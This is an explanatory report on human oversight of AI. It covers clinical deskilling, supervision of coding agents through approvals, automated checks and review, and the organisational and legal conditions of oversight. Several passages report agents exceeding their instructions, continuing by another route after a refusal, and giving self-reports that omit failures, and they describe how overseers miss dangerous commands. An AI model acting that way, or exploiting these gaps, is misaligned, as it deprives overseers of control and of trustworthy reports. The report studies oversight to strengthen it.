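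| Per 1,000 scans | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on blurred scans | 15 | 5 |
| Missed bleeds near the skull | 5 | 10 |
| Errors the radiologist catches | 13 | 6 |
| Errors that remain after review | 7 | 9 |

The tool makes five fewer errors, but two more errors reach patients. The radiologist is as skilled and careful as before, so neither a test of unaided reading nor a log of time spent on each scan would reveal the problem.

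### Where future overseers will gain their expertise

Most of today's radiologists learned by reading thousands of scans themselves. If AI takes over the routine ones, the next generation may have to check its readings without ever having properly done the job. Bainbridge reported the same concern about plants that depended on former manual operators. For AI this is still mostly a prediction, and testing it will take years because today's trainees must first become senior.

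Early evidence from endoscopy is reassuring. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists did no worse after the AI was removed than before they had it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that endoscopists who trained with AI later did better working independently than those who trained without it. However, they studied only six endoscopists, using existing records, so the result may reflect differences between those individuals.

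Evidence from students is less encouraging. INSEAD Knowledge describes research in which students who could get AI help on demand learned less and practised less. They knew they were relying on it too much but did not stop.

These results may differ because some learners still did the difficult part of the task themselves. An endoscopy trainee with AI still has to steer the instrument, inspect the bowel and decide whether a marked spot is a polyp, whereas a student who asks AI for the answer can skip the difficult part. If so, AI would harm training most where it does the junior's whole task, such as drafting the report that a resident used to write.

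A hospital can keep some of that work for trainees by hiding the AI's output until they have recorded their own reading, though this is slower and requires more supervision. The INSEAD researchers suggest a milder form of help, an alert that marks a decision as important without proposing an answer. In radiology, this would mean telling a resident to look at a scan again without showing where.

### What keeps skills up, and what it costs

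Organisations have several ways to slow these changes. Most are borrowed from other fields, and few have been tested with people who oversee AI.

| Method | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled unaided work | Recommended in aviation; indirect evidence from Poland is discouraging | Slower work, or loss of the AI's help |
| Simulator practice | Small trial with novice surgeons; no test with AI overseers | Equipment and time away from work |
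| Seeded errors with feedback | Short-term gains in experiments; routine use in airports | Preparing cases and keeping them away from real decisions |
| Retraining after updates | Untested as a programme | Testing each version and rewriting lessons |
| Rotation between oversight and hands-on work | Plausible but untested for AI oversight | More qualified staff and more handovers |

The most obvious remedy for deskilling is to schedule time for overseers to work unaided. The International Air Transport Association warns that continuous use of automation could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft, and guidelines now recommend regular manual flying. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes that surgeons likewise maintain their ability to work without AI and test it periodically.

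After the Polish centres introduced AI, their endoscopists still performed 47% of colonoscopies without it, yet their unaided detection of adenomas apparently fell. If the fall was real, working unaided on nearly half of cases did not prevent it. This work was not designed as practice, however, and practice with feedback on missed adenomas might work better.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) estimates how much unaided work would be enough. In its model, people gain skill only from cases that they work on actively and in which the AI fails, and they lose skill on the cases that they leave to the AI. Active work on a case that the AI gets right makes no difference either way. The share of cases they need to work on actively is

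h = γ / (φπ + γ),

where γ is the rate at which skill erodes, φ is the rate of learning and π is how often the AI fails. As failures become rarer, h rises towards 100%. For radiology, the model gives more than nine cases in ten, which would remove most of the reason for buying the AI.

That figure depends heavily on the assumption that overseers learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. If the AI fails in 2% of cases and φ is five times γ, the formula requires active work on 91% of cases. If overseers learn even a fifth as much from actively checking a correct output as from meeting a failure, the requirement falls to about 48%. Radiologists who read a scan themselves and then find out the diagnosis probably learn something whether or not the AI would have been wrong, so the true share is likely to be lower than nine in ten, though nobody knows by how much.

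Radiologists can practise reading scans unaided with less risk to patients if the hospital shows them the AI's output before they sign the report. If the comparison adds a minute per scan, doing it for ten of a day's 100 scans takes ten minutes. The hospital should schedule these readings, because overseers who can choose will probably practise too little. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much time and effort AI saves them, and that using it makes their estimates of time worse.

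Simulator practice does not put patients at risk. *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes an experiment in which 15 novices either trained on a simulator for keyhole surgery or received no training. Five months later, the trained group's performance had slipped slightly on the simulator but not in an operation on a live pig. This shows that skills learned on a simulator can last for months, but the experiment tested only beginners' manual skills. The pilots' results suggest that overseers should spend simulator time on diagnosing faults and deciding what to do. Surgeons without a simulator can rehearse an operation mentally, as *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay* (Kelc, Vogrin and Kelc, 2020) recommends. This costs almost nothing, but imagining a known procedure is unlikely to prepare anyone for an unfamiliar AI error.

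*Seeded errors with feedback* are the best-suited remedy for reduced checking, because they restore the experience of finding errors that a reliable system no longer provides. If a tool errs in 0.1% of cases, adding one seeded error per 100 scans means the radiologist encounters errors about eleven times as often. *Counting the Bandages* predicts that people who expect more errors check for at least as long, and usually longer. At three minutes per scan, the seeded errors add three minutes of reading per 100 scans. The software must reveal each seeded error as soon as the radiologist signs, before the report goes out. The hospital should also watch whether radiologists wrongly override more outputs. The Berlin experiments followed people for only a couple of hours, so it is unclear how often overseers need these reminders.

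*Retraining after updates* can take a lot of time if every new version triggers a full test. The test in the head-CT plan takes 12 hours, so 20 radiologists would spend 240 hours on each update. To save time, the hospital could run both versions on its old scans and pick out cases that only the new version gets wrong. Reading 20 of these with feedback would take a radiologist about an hour. The hospital could keep the full test for updates that change the kinds of error the tool makes, and ask the vendor to combine small updates.

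*Rotation* gives overseers regular hands-on work and breaks up long periods of monitoring. But people who spend less time with a system learn its weak points more slowly, and each handover risks losing information. Rotation is possible only where enough of the original work remains for people to do.

An organisation needs to measure overseers' unaided skill to find out whether its efforts to maintain that skill are working. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose giving periodic "AI-off" tests and dividing the change in score by the time between tests. They have tried this measure only in a computer simulation. Results from routine work vary too much by chance to track one person's skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, an endoscopist would need to perform about 820 colonoscopies in each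 period. Testing people on a fixed set of cases with known answers can give a useful result sooner, provided they do not see the cases often enough to remember them.

### Skills that no longer matter

Maintaining a skill takes time away from other work, and some skills are not worth that time. Few people mind that accountants add up columns more slowly than they did before calculators. If AI reads scans better than radiologists, one could argue that it is just as harmless for radiologists to get worse at reading them unaided.

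A skill needs to be maintained only if someone still needs it to oversee the AI system or take over from it. Suppose a head-CT tool measures the volume of a bleed. Radiologists can afford to lose their speed at calculating volumes by hand, but they need to keep a rough sense of volume so that they can tell when a figure is far too large for the bleed on the screen.

Detecting polyps without help passes the test more clearly. Pedersen and colleagues note that abnormal tissue can look different in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, and that the training data of the AI they used may not cover it. An endoscopist who relied on the AI for those patients could miss such tissue. In the Polish study, however, endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas as before, so the loss may affect only small growths that rarely become dangerous. If so, it matters less than the fall in the overall detection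 rate suggests, though doctors use that rate because higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

How many people need to be able to take over from the AI also depends on how long the organisation can wait. A department that can send its scans to another hospital during an outage needs fewer people who can read scans quickly without AI. A department that treats strokes at night cannot wait, so it needs someone with that skill on each shift. Before letting a skill fade, an organisation should also check whether people learn something else through it. Reading routine scans may no longer be necessary, but it may still be how residents learn what a normal brain looks like, which radiologists need to know to recognise when the AI is wrong.

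## Supervising AI agents

Most of the tools described so far offer one judgement within a task that a person carries out, but an AI agent can take over the whole task. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a fault, it may search files, change several of them, install a package, run tests and send the result to a shared server. The developer has to oversee those actions as well as the finished work. Most of the evidence on how people do this comes from software development, where they can often test the results. Supervision may be harder in fields such as medicine or law.

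### How agents change the overseer's task

Users of an AI agent usually have to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). The material they must judge is long and varied, including the agent's plans, its written reasoning, the tools it chooses and its exchanges with other programs. The written reasoning does not always match what drove the agent's actions, and an agent's report on its own work can leave out failures.

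Agents can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to work on parts of a task. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee could not tell what the sub-agents were doing or what instructions they were following. Oversight is probably even harder when one person supervises several agents at once, since people in the flight-simulator experiments mostly stopped checking the automated task when they had other tasks to do.

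The overseer may also have little time before an action takes effect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, but its longest working periods (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that an emergency stop or a rollback may not help if the agent has already done something irreversible.

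Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built, and Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, an agent would take about four irreversible actions in every 500. The overseer's attention is most valuable for those four, but many agents ask for it far more often.

People supervise agents in three main ways, which they often combine.

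| Way of supervising | What the person sees | How it fails | Skill it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A request to run a command, change a file or open a resource | Too many requests, or requests that do not show their effect | Working out what an action will do and whether the task calls for it |
| Watching and interrupting | A running log of reasoning and actions | The log moves too fast, or the action finishes first | Recognising early signs of trouble and knowing when to stop the agent |
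| Reviewing afterwards | The finished work, a list of changes, test results and a summary | The harm is already done, or there is too much to read | Expertise in the task and an independent way to test the result |

### Approving each action

Requiring approval for each action gives the overseer the most control in theory, because nothing happens without consent, but people who receive many requests stop reading them closely. This is called approval fatigue, and it resembles alert fatigue in clinical software. Spending 15 seconds on each of 200 requests would also take 50 minutes, which could cancel out the time the agent saved.

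Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not prove that users review them carelessly, because most requests are probably harmless, and a careful user would also approve 97% if only 3% deserved refusal.

An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

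Anthropic published these results to support replacing most approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. People who click quickly get through more requests, which may explain part of the fall. Even with these limitations, such a low hit rate for obvious dangers is hard to dismiss.

Independent studies also suggest that many people do not read permission requests carefully. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the respondents asked about permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share who read requests carefully may be lower. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants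 said they read requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to dismiss them.

The requests themselves are part of the problem. Most show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 they had approved a request that did not make its effect clear. (Some reports fell into both groups.)

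People seem to do better when requests are few and easy to understand. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, which the interface described in plain language. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

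| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| An automated check passes some actions and refers the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Users set their own rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

People who were asked to approve each action also refused 5.9% of the actions the task required. In the simulated day, 39% of the agent's actions were unwanted. If fewer than about 9% were unwanted, people refusing at these two rates would refuse more necessary actions than unwanted ones. That may still be acceptable, because a needless refusal often leads only to a second request, while an unwanted payment or deletion can be permanent.

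Participants who set rules in advance approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions referred to them, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action individually. The rules group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, but they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. It is unclear why they approved a larger share. Yan assigned some later recruits to the rules group without randomisation, so the groups may have differed. Some approvals may not have been mistakes either, since a user may be happy for an agent to phone the airport unasked.

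### Handing approvals to an automated check

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that commercial agents tend to offer a choice between frequent requests for permission and an automated reviewer that users can barely control. Anthropic made such a reviewer the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. It allows most actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

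In the experiment with paid testers, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on real behaviour, in which the check did somewhat worse. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the changes' history.

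Users know what they meant, so their review can add most when an action is clearly dangerous but it is unclear whether they consented to it. A request for approval could state the action's effect, quote the instruction that supposedly authorises it and show whether it is reversible. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing reversibility, and also suggest letting users refuse a whole approach as well as a single action. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits.

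### Watching an agent and interrupting it

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions than new users and interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

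For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them very familiar with programming. The developers said they rarely followed an agent's work live, and when they looked at its reasoning, they mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble through rough signs, such as an agent running for unusually long. Some found that correcting an agent partway through did not get it back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

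In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but 42.1% said they sometimes skip an agent's reasoning or stop reading it early because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. Being able to stop an agent is of limited use to people who don't follow its work closely enough to know when they should.

The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring less necessary. The findings may not hold for an agent that works for hours.

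### Reviewing the finished work

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards was the form of oversight the developers discussed most. It lets people work at their own pace, as the tutors who read chat logs did, but it can catch a mistake before it does harm only if the agent's work stays in a draft or a separate copy until it is reviewed.

Developers also understand code less well when they have not written it. One spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because the code was unfamiliar. If a reviewer asks the agent to fix a fault, the agent may alter other parts too, so the reviewer has to read everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers use to cope:

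- **Trusting the plan.** They check the agent's plan and assume that the agent followed it.
- **Trusting the tests.** They treat code that passes its tests as correct.
- **Skimming.** They glance over changes and summaries for anything odd.
- **Deferring in unfamiliar areas.** They accept the agent's work when they know too little to judge it.

Some of these shortcuts are riskier than others. Tests are a reasonable substitute for reading every line if someone has checked that they cover what the software must do. But if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding could affect both, just as the Royal Majesty's map and paper chart showed the same faulty position. Deferring to the agent is riskier, because the developer can't recognise the errors. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and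 finding that it "looked legit".

The developers also did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They limited what it could access, divided the work into small parts and revised plans with it. This may be a better use of attention than approving individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than error, but they show that people do engage with a plan. Oversight at this stage requires skill in dividing a task so that each part is easy to check, and in stating requirements that a human colleague would take for granted.

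### Neglect or better-targeted supervision

Anthropic interprets its usage data as a change of strategy in which experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when something needs correcting. It considers this a form of active monitoring. Salerno and colleagues found some support for this selectivity. About 77% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

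The rise in interruptions shows that people steer the agent more, but not necessarily that they catch more harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five leading reasons that Anthropic lists.

Other explanations are possible. A user who has switched off approvals can only step in by interrupting. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it.

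Neglect better explains some of the data. Among agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as tasks grow, but well-targeted supervision would not simply decrease on the hardest work. Time pressure also reduces supervision. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours.

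Whether fewer approvals are acceptable depends on what replaces them. A developer who confines the agent to a copy of the project, agrees a plan with it and tests the result before release may supervise it better than one who clicks through 200 requests. But someone who gives the agent access to live customer data because the requests are tiresome has stopped supervising it. In usage statistics, both the developer who uses these safeguards and the one who gives access to live data would appear as people who approve automatically. The makers of agents could distinguish them by placing harmless imitations of dangerous actions in the work of new and experienced users, and measuring how many each group catches.

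### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents weaken the abilities that oversight requires, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents give users large amounts of material, which pushes them towards quick judgements. Because the agent does the work, users get less practice in the task and lose track of its details, which makes them worse at judging the next result. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that users approve without scrutiny.

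The evidence for these steps varies in strength. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits the claim about attention, but it happened within a session and a rest might reverse it. Lasting loss of skill is less certain, because the deskilling studies in medicine gave mixed results and did not involve agents. The developers' difficulty with unfamiliar code shows that they didn't know that code well, but it doesn't show that they had become worse programmers. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, and it is still unconfirmed.

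A critic could object that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that search engines return results for users to judge, while agents take actions that users must authorise and keep track of. This difference explains why adapting to agents is harder, but doesn't show that people fail to adapt. Usage data show that people do change how they supervise, but no one has shown whether experienced users catch more or fewer of an agent's serious mistakes than new users do. It is therefore plausible that oversight degrades the overseer, though the evidence is stronger for a decline in attention within a session than for a loss of ability over months.

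Their proposed remedies do not depend on the strongest version of the argument.

| Remedy | Example | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's | Impractical for hundreds of small actions |
| Selecting what needs a decision | Related changes appear together, and software checks the routine ones | Someone must decide correctly what counts as routine |
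| Monitoring the overseer | Known errors in the agent's output, or a record of falling review times | Employers could use the records to judge staff |
| Training | Regular work without AI, and practice in judging fluent output | Takes time away from other work |
| Workload limits | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | More staff and more handovers |
| Role design | The overseer does not benefit from approving the output | The user of an agent usually does benefit |

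Selecting which requests need a human decision has the best support, because people miss more problems as requests accumulate and engage more with plans than with single commands. Deliberately inserting errors and giving people immediate feedback on whether they caught them also looks promising, but this still needs to be tested with AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing an inserted error could prompt a break or retraining.

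Reducing the number of requests also brings back a problem that Bainbridge described, in which an operator summoned by an alarm has little idea of what led to it. Claude Code returns to manual approval when its automated check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A user who has been doing something else for an hour must then judge the riskiest requests of the session without knowing much about what came before them. The interface should then show what the agent was trying to do, what the check blocked and what has already changed. Users could practise such handovers in a test project, where approving the wrong command does no damage.

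## What organisations must provide and the law requires

A user who is called back to an AI agent after an hour needs a clear display, some practice with such handovers, and time to work out what the agent has been doing. Designers and trainers cannot provide that time. The employer decides how many cases overseers handle, what they may overrule and what happens to them when they do. If the employer gets these decisions wrong, a well-trained overseer with a good interface may recognise an error and still let it through.

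### Job centres that almost never overruled the computer

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The program added up points for 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and time out of work, and the profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that about two-thirds of people had the second profile, which received most of the resources. About 30% had the third profile, which was for people with serious difficulties such as a chronic illness or an addiction. In practice, job centres offered them little.

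The government intended the program to advise clerks, who could accept or refuse each result. Early statistics suggest that they overrode just under 1 in 100 results. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

Such a low override rate would be fine if the program were nearly always right, but few people who dealt with it thought it was. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that clerks were reluctant to override the program even though they were critical of it. Automation bias therefore cannot fully explain the low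 override rate, and training clerks about it would probably have changed little.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists several obstacles. The clerks had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The way the program presented its results also made them hard to judge. Because these obstacles occurred together, the case cannot show which mattered most, but better training would have removed only some of them.

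The override rate also misses some of what clerks did. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that some clerks adjusted a person's profile to suit that person's expectations. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also describe clerks working around the program without openly correcting it. Clerks might have done this in the interview, when they had to match a person's main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 set options. Such workarounds may have helped individuals, but they hid the program's errors from anyone who relied on the override figures.

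Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the context in which oversight takes place. The paper's evidence from Poland suggests that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all influence oversight.

The clerks' power to override did not end the program. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the program used. The government then moved to abolish the program.

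### Time, authority and protection

An employer can calculate whether a caseload leaves enough time for oversight. If a clerk needs ten minutes to check a case properly and receives 60 cases in a seven-hour day, checking them all would take ten hours. The clerk must either check 42 and pass the rest unread, or spend seven minutes on each. The employer could hire more clerks or state which cases need a full check. The EDPS points out that the time needed also depends on the judgement involved. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than deciding whether it shows an offence.

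Performance targets can discourage staff from checking even when they know how. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two differed. According to the EDPS, employees were responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because targets prioritised volume over accuracy.

Overseers also need authority to change the outcome. In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in England, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

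Protection matters because a wrong override has an obvious author, while a wrong acceptance can look like the system's mistake. Let N be the blame an overseer expects for a needless override and M the blame for a missed error. An overseer who cared only about avoiding blame would override when the chance that the output is wrong was greater than

N / (N + M).

If the two kinds of blame are equal, this threshold is 50%. If a needless override brings nine times as much blame, the overseer has to be more than 90% sure that the system is wrong. Few people think only about blame, but the Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors would have made them more reluctant to override the system. A hospital might want radiologists to overrule the head-CT tool when they think there is a 20% chance that it has missed a bleed. The hospital could encourage this by promising not to penalise overrides made in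 good faith.

Overseers who have enough time and authority may still put their employer's interests ahead of those of the people affected. EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests before fairness. An employer that wants overseers to protect applicants has to make that an explicit part of the job.

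Overseers also need support from other people. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that their expertise depends on contact with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. Professionals who get a confident answer from an AI system may consult colleagues less often and so lose a source of criticism. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the experience of the university tutors who valued talking to each other about the learning assistant's conversations.

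### What the EU AI Act asks of designers and employers

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Its main oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. These include many systems for hiring, marking exams or deciding who receives public benefits, as well as AI in products such as medical devices.

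Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The design has to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
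- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Most of these abilities correspond to the preconditions that Gaube and colleagues identified. Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item on the list, because explaining the bias to the students in Skitka's study reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

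Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A manager who bans overrides would find it hard to comply. But the article does not mention time or caseload, so an overseer would have to argue that "support" includes enough time and a manageable caseload. It also does not require deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch. Article 87 protects people who report breaches of the Act, but a clerk who overrules a score is not necessarily reporting a breach.

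The Act would probably not have covered the Polish program, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people. EDPS deliberately covers such software. The Polish clerks would have had the same problems with time and authority if a machine-learning model had produced the scores.

### AI literacy and the postponed deadlines

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to AI systems in general. The original text, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act on 27 July 2026, now requires them only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The introduction to the Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026),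 explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller businesses.

Employers have to act but do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this as an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary model. The practical change may be modest, since the original wording already required only an organisation's best efforts.

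The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay is 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 12 months for the products covered by Annex I.

| Duty | Original start | Position after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Applies now, in its softened form |
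| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Start on 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, the softened Article 4 is therefore the Act's main training duty for most organisations that use AI. A general literacy course could satisfy it, although there is only weak evidence that such courses help people catch wrong answers. The head-CT tool would probably count as a medical device, so a hospital might have until August 2028 to comply with Article 26. Under the Omnibus, the Commission can also limit some of the high-risk requirements for products if other EU laws already give equivalent protection.

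### Standards still in preparation

The Act leaves much of the detail of what makes oversight effective to technical standards. If a provider follows a European standard that the Commission has officially recognised, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems, including one for human oversight. Their draft standard on oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. The work has taken longer than planned, which the Omnibus regulation cites as one reason why complying with the Act had become harder than expected. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of support such as these standards, but the final law has fixed dates, as A&O Shearman notes.

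ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission have been working on separate guidance for human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. In 2023 they also published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company can be certified under it, but the certificate covers management processes and does not show that the company's overseers catch errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wants standard measures of how well oversight performs. The hit rate and false-alarm rate would be obvious candidates.

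### Canada's graded training requirements

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has since revised, is more specific about training than Article 26. Federal departments must rate each system by the impact of its decisions, and the training requirements increase with the rating.

| Impact level | Training requirement |
|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | None |
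| II (moderate) | Documentation on the system's design and functions |
| III (high) | Documentation and completed training courses |
| IV (very high) | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion |

At levels III and IV, a person must also make the final decision. The directive covers rule-based software as well as AI, so it would apply to a federal system like the Polish program. Recurring courses make sense because overseers' knowledge of a system can become outdated, but someone can complete a course without learning to catch errors. Article 26 requires competence, which is closer to the real aim, but gives less guidance on how to achieve it.

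### Twelve assumptions that EDPS rejects

Many organisations design oversight around false beliefs. The EDPS describes twelve of them in its report, which it does not present as a legal interpretation or policy position.

| Flawed assumption | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in expected conditions | Real conditions vary, for example when road markings are missing |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It may not recognise that a case is beyond its abilities |
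| Automation does not influence human judgement | Its suggestions shape the options people consider |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The person may accept the output only because a machine produced it |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences or feel unqualified |
| People and machines work better together | Each can make the other's weaknesses worse |
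| Overseers have suitable ways to override the system | The controls may be slow, unclear or missing |
| Explanations improve oversight | A neat explanation can make a wrong output more convincing |
| Oversight makes up for a system's defects | Subtle errors escape notice, and organisations may test less |
| Overseers know what to do | Nobody may have told them when to step in |
| Overseers are able to do it | They may be distracted or have too little warning |
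| Overseers have the right intentions | Targets and company interests may pull them another way |

To counter these problems, EDPS recommends stable working conditions, enough time, freedom to override without reprisals, and training that includes examples of the system's failures. It also calls for clear interfaces and favours interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Outside auditors should examine the people as well as the software. One such audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Like the Polish figure, this percentage is of little use unless the auditors know which recommendations were wrong.

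Organisations with too many decisions to review individually can check a representative sample and look more closely at risky or uncertain cases. EDPS warns that these checks usually happen after the decisions have taken effect, and that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. It therefore recommends giving affected people ways to appeal and report problems. AlgorithmWatch reports that unemployed people in Poland had no right to challenge an automated decision or demand that a person intervene.

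Another recommendation is the "four-eyes principle", in which two people check an important decision. Its effect depends heavily on what happens when they disagree. In the earlier example, the AI errs in 20 of 1,000 cases, and each reviewer catches 45% of its errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs. If two such reviewers judge independently, the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Errors missed | Errors added | Total |
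|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| One reviewer | 11 | 29 | 40 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 6 | 58 | 64 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 16 | 1 | 17 |

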